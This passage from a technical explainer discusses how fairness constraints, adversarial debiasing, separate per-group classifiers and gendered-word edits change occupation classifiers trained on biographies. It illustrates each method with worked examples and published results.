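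Equal opportunity leads to a similar rule, but its adjustment applies only to actual surgeons. The threshold becomes 1 / (2 − E[d_A | x, y = 1]), which depends on the probability that a surgeon with this biography is a woman. With equal numbers of female and male surgeons and the same adjustments of ±0.3, probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% give thresholds of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends such rules to equalized odds and to groups defined by several attributes, such as gender and race. The threshold then depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group.

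Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved a related result for predicted numbers, such as salaries. With two groups, the most accurate group-blind prediction that satisfies demographic parity depends only on two quantities computed from a person's features, the ordinary prediction and an estimate of the person's group. They call this "indirectly implementing disparate treatment". In general, the constraint also changes the order of people within a group, just as the woman with a probability of 45% overtook the woman with 55%.

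Raising the base threshold for everyone can also make the classifier accept a biography that it rejected at a lower one. Suppose parity requires no adjustment at a base threshold of 0.5, but requires adjustments of ±0.3 at 0.6. A biography with a 48% probability of being a surgeon's and a q of 95% fails at 0.5. At 0.6, the adjustment lowers the threshold for this biography to about 0.47, so it passes.

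These proofs describe the best possible classifier when the true probabilities are known. A logistic regression trained on a limited set of biographies can only approximate it.

### When the adjustment cancels a penalty and when it exceeds it

Under the rule with adjustments of ±0.3, a word can change both the probability that the person is a surgeon and, through q, the decision threshold. Its net effect on the decision is the change in the surgeon probability plus 0.3 times the change in q. The table gives invented figures for biographies without pronouns.

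| Word added | Change in probability of "surgeon" | Change in q | Effect through the threshold | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "husband" | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| "mother" | −0.09 | +0.30 | +0.09 | 0 |
| "dance" | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| "romance" | 0 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| "paediatric" | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| "orthopaedic" | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.06 | +0.04 |

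The constraint removes most of the penalty on "husband" and all of the penalty on "mother". It turns the small penalty on "dance" into a reward twice as large, and gives weight to "romance", which had none. "Paediatric" and "orthopaedic" are legitimate clues to a surgeon's job, but the first leans feminine and the second masculine, so the constraint helps paediatric surgeons and hurts orthopaedic surgeons, whatever their gender.

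The classifier depends on the word less than before if the effect through the threshold is less than twice the original penalty, and more than before, in the opposite direction, if the effect is more than twice the penalty. The same pair of adjustments applies to every word, so it can cancel all the penalties only if they are proportional to the words' effects on q.

Whether this happens depends on where the gap between women and men comes from. Suppose the training labels understate women's qualifications, so that the probability of "surgeon" is r − 0.3q, where r reflects surgical experience and has the same distribution for both genders. Adjustments of ±0.3 add 0.3q back, so the decision depends only on r, and the constraint completely removes the dependence on gendered words.

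If the labels are accurate, the ordinary classifier ignores gender, and fewer of the women are surgeons, then the selection rates for women and men still differ. A demographic-parity constraint has no penalty on feminine wording to cancel in this case, so it adds a reward for feminine wording instead. The biographies fit this case at least partly, since the women and men in them do hold different jobs. Equal opportunity is less demanding here because it allows the numbers of female and male surgeons to differ. It can still make the classifier reward feminine wording if female surgeons are harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to gendered words.

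The same adjustment also changes coefficients. In the reductions approach, adjustments of ±0.3 give female surgeons a training weight of 1.3 and other women 0.7, while male surgeons get 0.7 and other men 1.3. If "she" occurs in every woman's biography and in no man's, and a logistic regression fits the data exactly, these weights raise the coefficient of "she" by 2 × log(1.3/0.7), or about 1.24. This changes a coefficient of −0.7 to +0.54, which is slightly weaker, but changes −0.3 to +0.94, which is about three times as strong. Reweighing can also reverse the sign, but its weights are fixed in advance, while training under a constraint can keep raising the adjustment until the selection rates are equal.

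### Full and partial clues to gender

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies "disparate learning processes", its term for methods that use group labels in training but produce a group-blind classifier.

Their main theorem holds fixed the share of women and the share of men that a classifier selects. The most accurate classifier then selects the people in each group who are most likely to be surgeons, using one threshold for women and another for men. If a group-blind classifier selects anyone else, it rejects someone more likely to be a surgeon and selects someone of the same gender who is less likely. For example, if it selects a woman with a probability of 0.4 instead of a woman with 0.8, the expected number of correct decisions about the two falls from 1.4 to 0.6. A group-blind classifier can therefore match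 the accuracy of group thresholds only by making the same decisions. The theorem covers limits on either the difference or the ratio between selection rates, and assumes that the true probabilities are known and that ties are negligible.

If the other inputs reveal gender completely, a sufficiently flexible group-blind classifier can reproduce the group thresholds. Unedited biographies from Bias in Bios meet this condition because De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The classifier can then satisfy a constraint by changing only how it uses "she" and "he". It treats women with equal probabilities of being surgeons the same, because q is 1 for all of them. The constraint also leaves any penalty on "mother" in place, since that word adds no information about gender beyond what "she" provides.

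Deleting names and pronouns leaves only weak clues to gender. Because each clue is weak, a classifier trained with a fairness constraint has to combine many of them and make larger adjustments to their weights.

Suppose that q averages 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. Adjustments of ±0.3 put the women's average threshold only 0.06 below the men's, compared with 0.30 when pronouns reveal gender. Restoring the gap of 0.30 would require adjustments of ±1.5, which make the threshold 1.25 − 1.5q. When q is 0.9, the threshold is below zero, so the classifier labels the person a surgeon regardless of the rest of the biography. When q is 0.1, the threshold is above 1, so the classifier never labels the person a surgeon. Deleting explicit gender markers before imposing demographic parity can therefore make a classifier depend more on gender-correlated words.

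Lipton and colleagues note that the constraint gives developers a perverse incentive to add inputs that predict gender and have nothing to do with the job, because these inputs could improve the constrained classifier's results.

### Hair length in simulated hiring

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 2,000 simulated job applicants, half of them women. They used 70% of the applicants for training and the rest for testing. Past hiring depended only on work experience. The probability of being hired was about 5% with 9 years of experience, 50% with 10.2 years and 99% with 12 years. Men had an average of 11 years and women 5, so employers had hired many more men.

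The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring. On a scale from 0 to 35, women averaged 17.5 and men about 7.8. Based on hair length alone, an applicant with a value of 5 has a 19% chance of being a woman, and one with a value of 17.5 has a 77% chance.

An ordinary classifier used experience and not hair length to make hiring decisions. Lipton and colleagues then applied a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the correlation between gender and a classifier's scores. The hiring rates became almost equal, with the women's rate at 105% of the men's, but the classifier now scored people higher for having long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience whom the ordinary classifier would have accepted. It also accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have qualified them.

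The ordinary classifier put no weight on hair length, so the constraint created that dependence. The simulation is deliberately simple, with only two inputs and a large difference in experience between women and men. It shows that a constraint can have this effect, but not how large the effect would be among the thousands of words in real biographies.

### University admissions and public datasets

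For a more realistic test, Lipton and colleagues used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. The university's admission rates for women and men differed by no more than one percentage point. To simulate discrimination, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as "rejected". The inputs included test scores, country of origin and areas of interest, but not gender. They predicted gender only weakly, as a model trained to do so ranked a random woman above a random man 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

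Adding the constraint changed 43 students in the test data from admitted to rejected. Five of them were women, and all five had applications that resembled men's. Many of the students who gained admission were men whose applications resembled women's. However, the classifier used for comparison was trained on the altered labels, which already pushed it towards penalising feminine applications. The count does not show how many changes corrected that penalty and how many went beyond it.

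Without a constraint, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The constraint raised this to 77.6%, the highest the method could reach. Group thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and could reach about 100% while losing less than one point of accuracy.

The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The percentages below are the protected group's selection rate divided by everyone else's. The last column shows what group thresholds achieved at the same accuracy as the constrained classifier.

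| Dataset and protected attribute | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: ratio | Constrained: accuracy | Constrained: ratio | Group thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 0.85 | 31% | 0.85 | 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing, marital status | 0.89 | 82% | 0.89 | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit, gender | 0.82 | 88% | 0.74 | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee turnover, marital status | 0.87 | 65% | 0.86 | 69% | 100.4% |
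| Customer turnover, marital status | 0.80 | 49% | 0.79 | 84% | 100.2% |

Group thresholds came closer to parity on every dataset, partly because the method they were compared with was weak. That method made the ratio worse on both datasets where the protected attribute was gender. Lipton and colleagues explain that it solves its constrained problem only approximately. A better algorithm would narrow the difference, although by their theorem no group-blind classifier could outperform ideal group thresholds.

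### The case for group thresholds, and the objections

Besides accuracy, Lipton and colleagues give several reasons to prefer separate thresholds for each group where the law permits them. Thresholds preserve the ranking of people within each group. If a developer never raises the women's threshold above the ordinary one, no woman who would have qualified anyway is harmed. Policymakers can debate two thresholds more easily than a training algorithm's tuning parameter. The classifier's probabilities also keep their meaning, because the thresholds change only the decisions based on them.

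These benefits depend on accurate probability estimates. The theorem assumes complete knowledge of how the data arise, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that imbalanced or unrepresentative datasets can make such estimates difficult to obtain. Labels may also reflect past discrimination. If employers passed over mothers, a classifier trained on their decisions will rank mothers lower, and group thresholds will preserve that ranking.

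Group thresholds may also be illegal, because they use each person's gender. Lipton and colleagues separate the legal concepts from the technical ones that researchers often give the same names. In US employment law, disparate treatment covers both decisions explicitly based on a protected characteristic and intentional discrimination through a stand-in, as with literacy tests for voters. They use "treatment disparity" to mean only that a model formally treats members of different groups differently. Disparate impact in law concerns unjustified harm from apparently neutral practices, whereas "impact disparity" means any difference in outcomes.

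A group-blind classifier has no treatment disparity in the formal sense, but it may still amount to disparate treatment in law. Lipton and colleagues argue that a classifier that infers gender from other inputs and acts on it should be no less legally suspect than one that receives gender directly. They also note that disparate treatment is illegal by definition, while the legal status of treatment disparity is debated. However, they accept that using group labels only during training fits well with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court ruling on promotion tests, because it resembles designing a fair test in advance. Their argument therefore weakens the legal case for group-blind classifiers but does not establish that group thresholds are lawful.

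Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) add in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that a group-blind constraint on computer science admissions can favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in more male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This disadvantages women in the male-dominated subfields and gives female applicants a reason to stay where women are already well represented. A constrained occupation classifier could have the same effect on women in orthopaedic surgery.

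Lipton and colleagues also criticize group thresholds. They argue that equal selection rates are not a sufficient goal, because the right response to a disparity depends on what caused it and who is responsible for correcting it. They accept that some people will regard group thresholds as a form of discrimination, and that their theorem does not directly cover equal opportunity.

### Changes in feature importance on tabular data

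Two more recent studies compared what classifiers relied on before and after adding a fairness constraint. Both used tabular data rather than text, so they cannot show whether a constraint changes a text classifier's dependence on words like "she" or "romance".

In Anderson and Visweswaran's tests of the reductions approach, the correlation between the old and new SHAP rankings was 0.82 to 0.95 for models built from many decision trees, which put them between logistic regressions and neural networks. In the neural network that predicted children's urinary tract infections, the rankings changed more for Black children (a correlation of 0.57) than for other children (0.75).

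The paper describes many of these changes as statistically significant, but its test does not support that because it checks only whether the correlation between the two rankings differs from zero. The infection data had just seven inputs, so even a correlation of 0.93 failed the strictest version of the test, and the paper counts this failure as evidence that the rankings differ. The study also did not measure how much the rankings would change if the same model were trained again.

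Race was one of the seven inputs in the infection data, so those models did not have to infer it. The rankings also use the average size of each attribution and ignore its direction. If a constraint changed the coefficient of "she" from −0.7 to +0.54, the rankings would show only a modest fall in importance. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that SHAP can distort attributions when inputs are correlated. Inputs that reveal a person's group are usually correlated with it and often with one another.

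In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications from a privileged and a disadvantaged group. They created 16 scenarios by varying the groups' relative sizes and how strongly the lender favoured the privileged group. When they trained boosted decision trees on each complete dataset, the reductions approach with demographic parity had the best fairness scores in all 16.

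Shapley values showed how much single inputs and pairs of inputs contributed to the predictions. In the least biased scenario, loan history dominated the unconstrained classifier's prediction, and the fairness constraint spread influence over more inputs. In the most biased scenario, the constraint reduced the contribution of the loan amount but did not weaken the strongest pair of inputs. Some contributions changed from positive to negative.

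These results come from randomly chosen single applications, although Inácio and colleagues report that the patterns held in most cases. The threshold rule would produce a similar spread if many inputs each revealed a little about a person's group. The study did not separate inputs that reveal the group from other inputs, so its results fit this explanation but do not confirm it.

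## Covariance penalties, adversaries and separate classifiers for each gender

Reweighing and the reductions approach change the weights or labels of training examples. Other methods add a penalty to the loss function, train a second model to predict gender from the classifier's output, or train a separate classifier for each gender. These methods change the classifier's dependence on gendered words in different ways.

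### A penalty based on names

Employers may not know applicants' gender, or may not be allowed to use it. Romanov and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that needs only people's names, and only during training. It relies on word embeddings of names, which reflect gender, race and age. When they grouped the names in the biographies into 12 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings, two clusters contained mostly female names, one mostly male names and one mostly Asian names.

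Each person's name vector n is the average of the embeddings of their first and last names. Training minimises the usual loss L plus a penalty, called the covariance-constrained loss (CoCL), whose strength is set by λ:

L_total = L + λ L_CoCL

For each occupation c, the penalty uses only the people who really have that occupation. If p is the predicted probability of a person's true occupation, and a bar marks an average over those people, then

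l_c = average of (p − p̄)(n − n̄)

L_CoCL is the average of |l_c| over all occupations. Because n is a list of numbers, so is l_c, and |l_c| is its length.

Suppose, for simplicity, that n is a single number, 1 for women's names and −1 for men's. If half the surgeons are women, and the average p is 0.5 for female surgeons and 0.7 for male ones, the covariance is −0.1, which is half the difference. Moving the covariance toward zero brings the two averages closer together. The penalty therefore resembles equal opportunity, but it compares probabilities instead of decisions. If only 15% of surgeons were women, the same difference would give a covariance of about −0.05, so the penalty is weaker in occupations with a greater gender imbalance.

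A second version, the cluster-constrained loss (CluCL), averages p within each cluster of names and penalises squared differences between these averages. It weights all clusters equally, regardless of size, but can reduce only the biases that the clusters capture.

As with constraints on group rates, training can reduce either penalty by weakening the effect of "she" or by making another word that is common in female surgeons' biographies count more towards "surgeon". The finished classifier doesn't use names, so any improvement also applies to a woman called Alex, whose name gives little indication of her gender.

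Romanov and colleagues tested both versions on census data, with invented names that matched each person's recorded gender and race, and on biographies. These are the results for λ = 2:

| Data | Penalty | Average true positive rate | RMS gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | None | 79.5% | 29.9 |
| Census income | CluCL | 79.3% | 25.9 |
| Census income | CoCL | 79.0% | 16.3 |
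| Biographies | None | 78.8% | 17.3 |
| Biographies | CluCL | 78.1% | 16.5 |
| Biographies | CoCL | 77.9% | 16.9 |
| Biographies without names and pronouns | None | 78.5% | 11.1 |
| Biographies without names and pronouns | CluCL | 77.8% | 11.2 |
| Biographies without names and pronouns | CoCL | 77.5% | 10.8 |

CoCL nearly halved the gap on the census data but barely changed it on the biographies, where deleting names and pronouns reduced it far more. Romanov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The classifier had a weight for each of more than 11,000 words, and CluCL reduced the gap to 5 points on the training biographies without a similar improvement on new ones. On the census data, strengthening CoCL's penalty to λ = 6 cut the gap further, to 4.6 points, but lowered the average true positive rate by 7.3%. Removing the gap completely would have reduced that rate to the 50% expected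 from guessing.

The classifier had only one layer, so its weights could be compared directly. On the census data, CoCL moved the weights for "female" and "male" much closer to zero. In the surgeon model, it also shrank the negative weights on "she" and "her", but by less. The penalty therefore reduced dependence on these explicit gender markers without removing it.

### Training against a model that predicts gender

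*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains two models together. The predictor estimates the label, such as "surgeon", and the adversary predicts the person's gender from the predictor's probability. Training improves the adversary's predictions while changing the predictor so that its output reveals less about gender.

Let L_P be the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's. The gradient ∇ lists how steeply a loss rises as each of the predictor's weights increases. Each step moves the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

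∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

The first term makes the predictor more accurate. The second, proj(∇L_P), is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. Subtracting it keeps improvements to the predictor from also helping the adversary. The third term makes the adversary less accurate, and α sets how strongly.

Suppose a surgeon model has a negative coefficient for "she" and a positive one for "surgical". With invented numbers, ∇L_P is (0.4, −1.0) for the two words, so ordinary training would make "she" more negative and "surgical" more positive. ∇L_A is (0.5, 0), because moving the coefficient of "she" towards zero makes gender harder to predict. The projection is (0.4, 0), and with α = 1 the whole expression is (−0.5, −1.0). A step size of 0.1 raises the coefficient of "she" by 0.05 and that of "surgical" by 0.10. Without the projection, and with α = 0.5, the entry for "she" would be 0.4 − 0.25 =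 0.15, and its coefficient would still become more negative.

Training against an adversary discourages the use of gendered words more directly than equalising a single error rate. Suppose a classifier gives every male surgeon a probability of 0.9 of being a surgeon, but "she" lowers every female surgeon's probability from 0.9 to 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate is 100% for both genders, so a constraint on that rate has no effect. But the adversary can predict gender from the scores, so training still pushes the classifier to rely less on "she". On biographies, Cheng, Mackey and colleagues found that adversarial training had the lowest social norm bias scores of the methods they tried with word lists and embeddings.

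But the adversary receives only the score, so it cannot detect gendered words whose effects cancel out. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with simulated people from two groups, r = 0 and r = 1. The predictor receives r and a noisy measurement u, which averages one unit higher in the second group. Ordinary training gave log-odds of about 0.7u + 0.7r. Adversarial training for demographic parity gave about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r offsets the group difference in u, so u − r has the same distribution in both groups.

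In a biography, r could be the word "she" and u the combined effect of gender-correlated words. A swap test on "she" would then find a shift of 0.6 instead of 0.7, in the opposite direction. Without r, the predictor in this simulation could achieve demographic parity only by ignoring u. Deleting pronouns before adversarial training therefore pushes the classifier to rely less on gender-correlated words, including those useful for recognising an occupation. With many such words, the classifier could also use some to offset others.

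### An adversary with and without the true label

For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people who have the label in question, such as actual surgeons.

The earlier example with 400 biographies shows the difference. In it, 40 of the 200 women and 100 of the 200 men are surgeons. An adversary given only a perfect classifier's predictions can classify every predicted surgeon as a man and everyone else as a woman, which is correct 65% of the time. Training will therefore push the classifier away from perfect predictions, perhaps by reducing the weight on "surgical" or by making feminine wording raise the score for surgeon.

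An adversary that receives the true label can already use it to guess gender, so a perfect classifier's predictions don't help it. The predictions help only if women's and men's scores differ among surgeons or among non-surgeons. Training against this adversary is therefore less likely to weaken legitimate clues to an occupation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the best possible adversary gains nothing from the predictions, the classifier satisfies the chosen definition of fairness. They give conditions under which training would reach that point, but acknowledge that most neural networks don't meet them.

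They tested the version for equalized odds on the census data, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year:

| | Women, ordinary | Women, adversarial | Men, ordinary | Men, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between women and men were not statistically significant. But the true positive rates became similar almost entirely because the classifier recognised fewer high-earning men. Training was also hard to control. Before the researchers began increasing α gradually, the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds.

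Adversarial training was also applied to word analogies. The three closest answers to "he is to she as doctor is to what?" were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" before the training, and "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" afterwards.

### Information that remains after adversarial training

An adversary can also work on a network's internal representation instead of its output. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary predicted the author's race, gender or age from the representation. They then trained a probe, which they call an attacker, to predict the same attribute from each trained network's representation. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

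| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries were right only about half the time by the end of training, which wrongly suggested that the information was gone. An attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, did better. Its accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets that the network had not seen.

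Stronger adversaries helped only up to a point. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. Recent work, such as *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025), still uses ensembles of adversaries as a baseline on biographies.

Rare words may explain part of the problem. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten attackers to predict the race of a tweet's author. The tweets that nearly all the attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which they were evenly split. Few training updates involve a rare word, so adversarial training has little opportunity to change how the network represents it. In biographies, the method could therefore correct for "she" but miss an uncommon word that appears mostly in women's biographies.

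These results show that a representation can still contain gender even if an adversary fails to predict it during training. They concern whether the representation encodes gender, race and age, and an attacker's success doesn't prove that the network uses the information that remains. They also don't directly test Zhang and colleagues' adversary, which acts on the final prediction.

### A separate classifier for each gender

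Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, train a separate classifier on each group and apply to each person the one trained on their group. A single linear classifier has to give a word the same weight for everyone. In an extreme case, where a feature indicates a positive label in one group and a negative label in the other, no single linear classifier can do better than guessing in both groups, even if it receives the group as an input. Two separate classifiers can be perfect in this case.

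For each group, the method first produces several classifiers that label different numbers of people as positive. In practice, these can be one model with different thresholds. It then tries every combination of one classifier per group and keeps the one with the lowest joint loss, which for demographic parity is

λ × (error rate) + (1 − λ) × Σ |s_k − s̄|

Here s_k is the share of group k labelled positive, s̄ is the average of these shares, and λ sets how heavily accuracy is weighted relative to parity. Suppose that in the example with 400 biographies, one pair of classifiers labels 16% of women and 45% of men as surgeons, with 54 mistakes. With λ = 0.5, its joint loss is (0.5 × 0.135) + (0.5 × 0.29), or about 0.21. A second pair makes the same number of mistakes but labels 24% of the women as surgeons, which lowers the joint loss to about 0.17, so the method selects the second pair.

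This procedure is guaranteed to find the best combination of classifiers if two conditions hold. The training algorithm must find the most accurate classifier for each number of positive labels, and the joint loss must never rise when a group has fewer errors and the same number of positive labels. The guarantee covers demographic parity but not equal opportunity, because a penalty on differences in false negative rates can rise when one group has fewer errors.

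If "she" appears in every woman's biography, a classifier trained only on women's biographies cannot use the word to distinguish surgeons from other women, because it adds the same amount to every score, as the constant b does. An L2 penalty on the word's coefficient but not on b will push that coefficient to zero. "He" can still matter in the women's model because it appears in only some women's biographies, where it refers to someone else.

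Separate classifiers remove the influence of words that matter only as clues to gender. "Football", in the earlier example, has no connection with occupation within either gender, so using it would not improve either model's predictions. But a gender-correlated word can keep its influence if it also distinguishes surgeons from other people of the same gender. Suppose "mother" appears in 5% of female surgeons' biographies and 10% of other women's. If it were the only word in the women's model, its coefficient would be about −0.75.

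A system that infers gender from pronouns can depend heavily on "she" even if the word's coefficient is zero. Changing "she" to "he" would send the biography to the men's model, which may give different weights to every other word. A swap test will miss this dependence unless it includes the change of model.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for each model. Dwork and colleagues address this by adding the other group's examples at a reduced weight. In the training set described earlier, a weight of 0.25 would give the 1,090 male surgeons a total weight of about 273 in the women's model, compared with 190 for the female surgeons. "She" would then vary in the training data again and could gain a coefficient. If the biographies contained no pronouns, "football" could again serve as a clue to gender.

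In tests on 47 public datasets, each with an arbitrary two-valued column treated as the sensitive attribute, the method reduced the loss on many and increased it on far fewer. Without examples borrowed from the other group, separate classifiers did much worse than a single classifier on a number of datasets.

Dwork and colleagues also trained classifiers to find suits in photographs, using 462 images of men in suits and 44 of women in suits. A single classifier for both genders and separate classifiers for each gender agreed on eight of the ten women most likely to be wearing a suit. The two women whom only the single classifier chose wore a tuxedo and a blazer, which were more typical of the men. Adding gender as an input did not change the single classifier's top ten. Its choices resemble social norm bias, but Dwork and colleagues present them only as an anecdote, and both approaches were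 94.5% accurate.

Using separate classifiers requires knowing each person's gender at prediction time, and Dwork and colleagues note that using different weights for different groups is illegal in hiring in some jurisdictions. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) instead trains a model to assign each person to one of several classifiers. With biographies, that model could itself rely on gendered words. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that on medical images, separate classifiers built on a shared representation can perform worse for a disadvantaged group. It gives each group its own representation as well as its own classifier.

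### Recent tests on biographies

Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, combine a penalty with a model that predicts gender. They train the gender model first and then freeze it. The occupation classifier minimises

L + β I(Z_y, Z_a)

Z_y is the occupation classifier's internal representation of a biography, Z_a is the gender model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. I is the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is zero when the two representations are independent. A third network estimates it from pairs of representations, some from the same biography and others matched at random. The network is trained to maximize the difference between the average scores it gives the two kinds of pairs, within a limit on how sharply its scores can change, and that difference is the estimate.

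The biographies do not need gender labels. A gender model trained on 8,640 artificial sentences identified gender in the biographies with 98.1% accuracy. The occupation classifier trained using this model had an RMS gap of 11.1 points, compared with 11.0 when the gender model was trained on 1% of the biographies and 14.9 with ordinary training. The transfer from artificial sentences to biographies was easy because the biographies still contained explicit gender markers.

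Leteno and colleagues also compared their penalty with adversarial training and with Han and colleagues' network, which takes gender as an input and has a separate component for each gender. All the methods used text representations from a model based on the language model Mistral. "Balanced" means training also adjusted for the number of women and men in each occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap (points) | Probe accuracy for gender |
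|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 13.9 | 97.9% |
| Dependency penalty | 85.2% | 10.0 | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 84.8% | 9.7 | 89.1% |
| Adversarial, balanced | 84.3% | 8.6 | 86.2% |
| Separate components | 85.3% | 16.5 | 100.0% |
| Separate components, balanced | 84.4% | 7.3 | 99.9% |

Separate components for each gender increased the gap when used alone but produced the smallest gap when combined with balancing. The combined network received gender as an input, so it unsurprisingly encoded gender almost perfectly. Adversarial training removed more gender information but left a slightly larger gap.

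Strengthening the dependency penalty had a similar effect. In a test with BERT, raising β from 1 to 100 reduced the probe's accuracy at recovering gender from 96.7% to 77.7%, but the RMS gap in true positive rates rose from 11.0 to 12.1 points and the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.2%. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the RMS gap measures how much a prediction would change if "she" became "he" or "mother" were removed from the text.

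## Deleting, neutralising or swapping gendered words in the text

Covariance penalties, adversaries and separate classifiers all leave the text of the biographies unchanged. Researchers can also edit the gendered words, or penalise a classifier when its score depends on them. Both approaches directly target dependence on gendered words, but mainly those on a list, and they can narrow or widen the gaps between groups.

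### One sentence through each method

Suppose a surgeon's biography contains the invented sentence "Mrs Anna Cole leads her surgical team and writes romance novels."

| Method | What the classifier trains on |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "Cole leads surgical team and writes romance novels" |
| Neutralisation | "Mx A. Cole leads their surgical team and writes romance novels" |
| Counterfactual augmentation | The original and "Mr Adam Cole leads his surgical team and writes romance novels", both labelled "surgeon" |
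| Counterfactual logit pairing | The original, with a penalty if the "Mr Adam Cole" version gets a different score |

Deletion makes sentences ungrammatical. This hardly matters for a word-list classifier, but a language model then has to process sentences unlike those it was trained on. Neutralisation keeps the sentence readable and hides the original word, for example by replacing "her" or "his" with "their". With either method, the system should make the same edits to every new biography. Augmentation and pairing change only the training, so the finished classifier can classify unedited text. Augmentation also doubles the training set, and *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) lists the longer training time among augmentation's drawbacks.

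Suppose a classifier gives "surgeon" log-odds of 0.2 for the original sentence and 1.2 for the swapped one, which are probabilities of 55% and 77%. Under augmentation, the losses on the two sentences are 0.60 and 0.26. Training raises the lower score faster because its loss is larger, so the difference shrinks. This effect fades as the classifier becomes confident. At log-odds of 5 and 6, both losses are below 0.01, although the scores still differ by 1.

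Logit pairing, which Garg and colleagues adapted from research on making classifiers robust to small changes in their input, penalises the difference itself. Training minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the usual loss, g(x) is the log-odds for text x, and E is the average over its swapped versions x′. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the example sentence has a loss of 0.60 and a penalty of 1.0. The penalty would still be 1.0 if the two log-odds were 5 and 6. To save computation, training uses one randomly chosen swapped version of each text at a time.

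### What happens to the remaining words

In a word-list classifier, augmentation can make the coefficients of "she" and "he" equal. Every text with "she" has a copy with "he" and the same label, so swapping the two coefficients would not change the loss. With an L2 penalty, only one set of coefficients has the lowest loss, so the coefficients of "she" and "he" must be equal. Reweighing does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with "female" and "chief", it reversed the sign of the coefficient of "female", whereas deletion or augmentation would make it zero.

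However, both would raise the coefficient of "chief" from 2.60 to 2.87. "Chief" is more common in men's biographies and most of the surgeons are men, so the classifier partly uses "chief" in place of "female". "Football" would also gain some weight, as in the earlier example. Removing explicitly gendered words can therefore make a classifier depend more on words correlated with gender, which helps explain why deletion left substantial gaps in the Bias in Bios experiments.

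Augmentation can nearly eliminate one measure of dependence on gender while only slightly reducing the gap in true-positive rates between men and women. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) altered the gender information in each biography's internal representation and added the altered copies to the training data. The estimated average effect of gender on predictions fell from 0.088 to 0.003, but the average true-positive-rate gap fell only from 0.070 to 0.060. The estimate used the same kind of alteration as the training copies, so the classifiers might still respond to gendered words that this alteration doesn't capture.

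Results were better in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), which converts altered representations back into text. Removing gender indications from the biographies reduced the RMS gap from 14.3 to 11.2 points and accuracy from 86.4% to 85.3%. Adding the generated texts to the original biographies reduced the gap further and slightly improved accuracy. The generated texts can change more than the words on a fixed list, which may explain the better results.

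In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), adding a copy of each sentence with the gendered pronouns swapped cut the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 points to 0.7, with a small loss of overall accuracy. Adding examples written by a language model reduced the gap to 1.9 points. The paper presents the smaller gap as evidence that augmentation reduces dependence on gender, but an accuracy gap doesn't measure dependence.

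### Incomplete lists and implausible swaps

In the original version of counterfactual augmentation, Lu and colleagues (2018) swapped the words in 124 pairs such as "man" and "woman". *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes a refinement that leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to someone named in the text. Without this rule, "she" and "queen" would become "he" and "king" in a passage about Queen Elizabeth. In a biography, though, most pronouns refer to a named person, so the rule would block most of the useful swaps.

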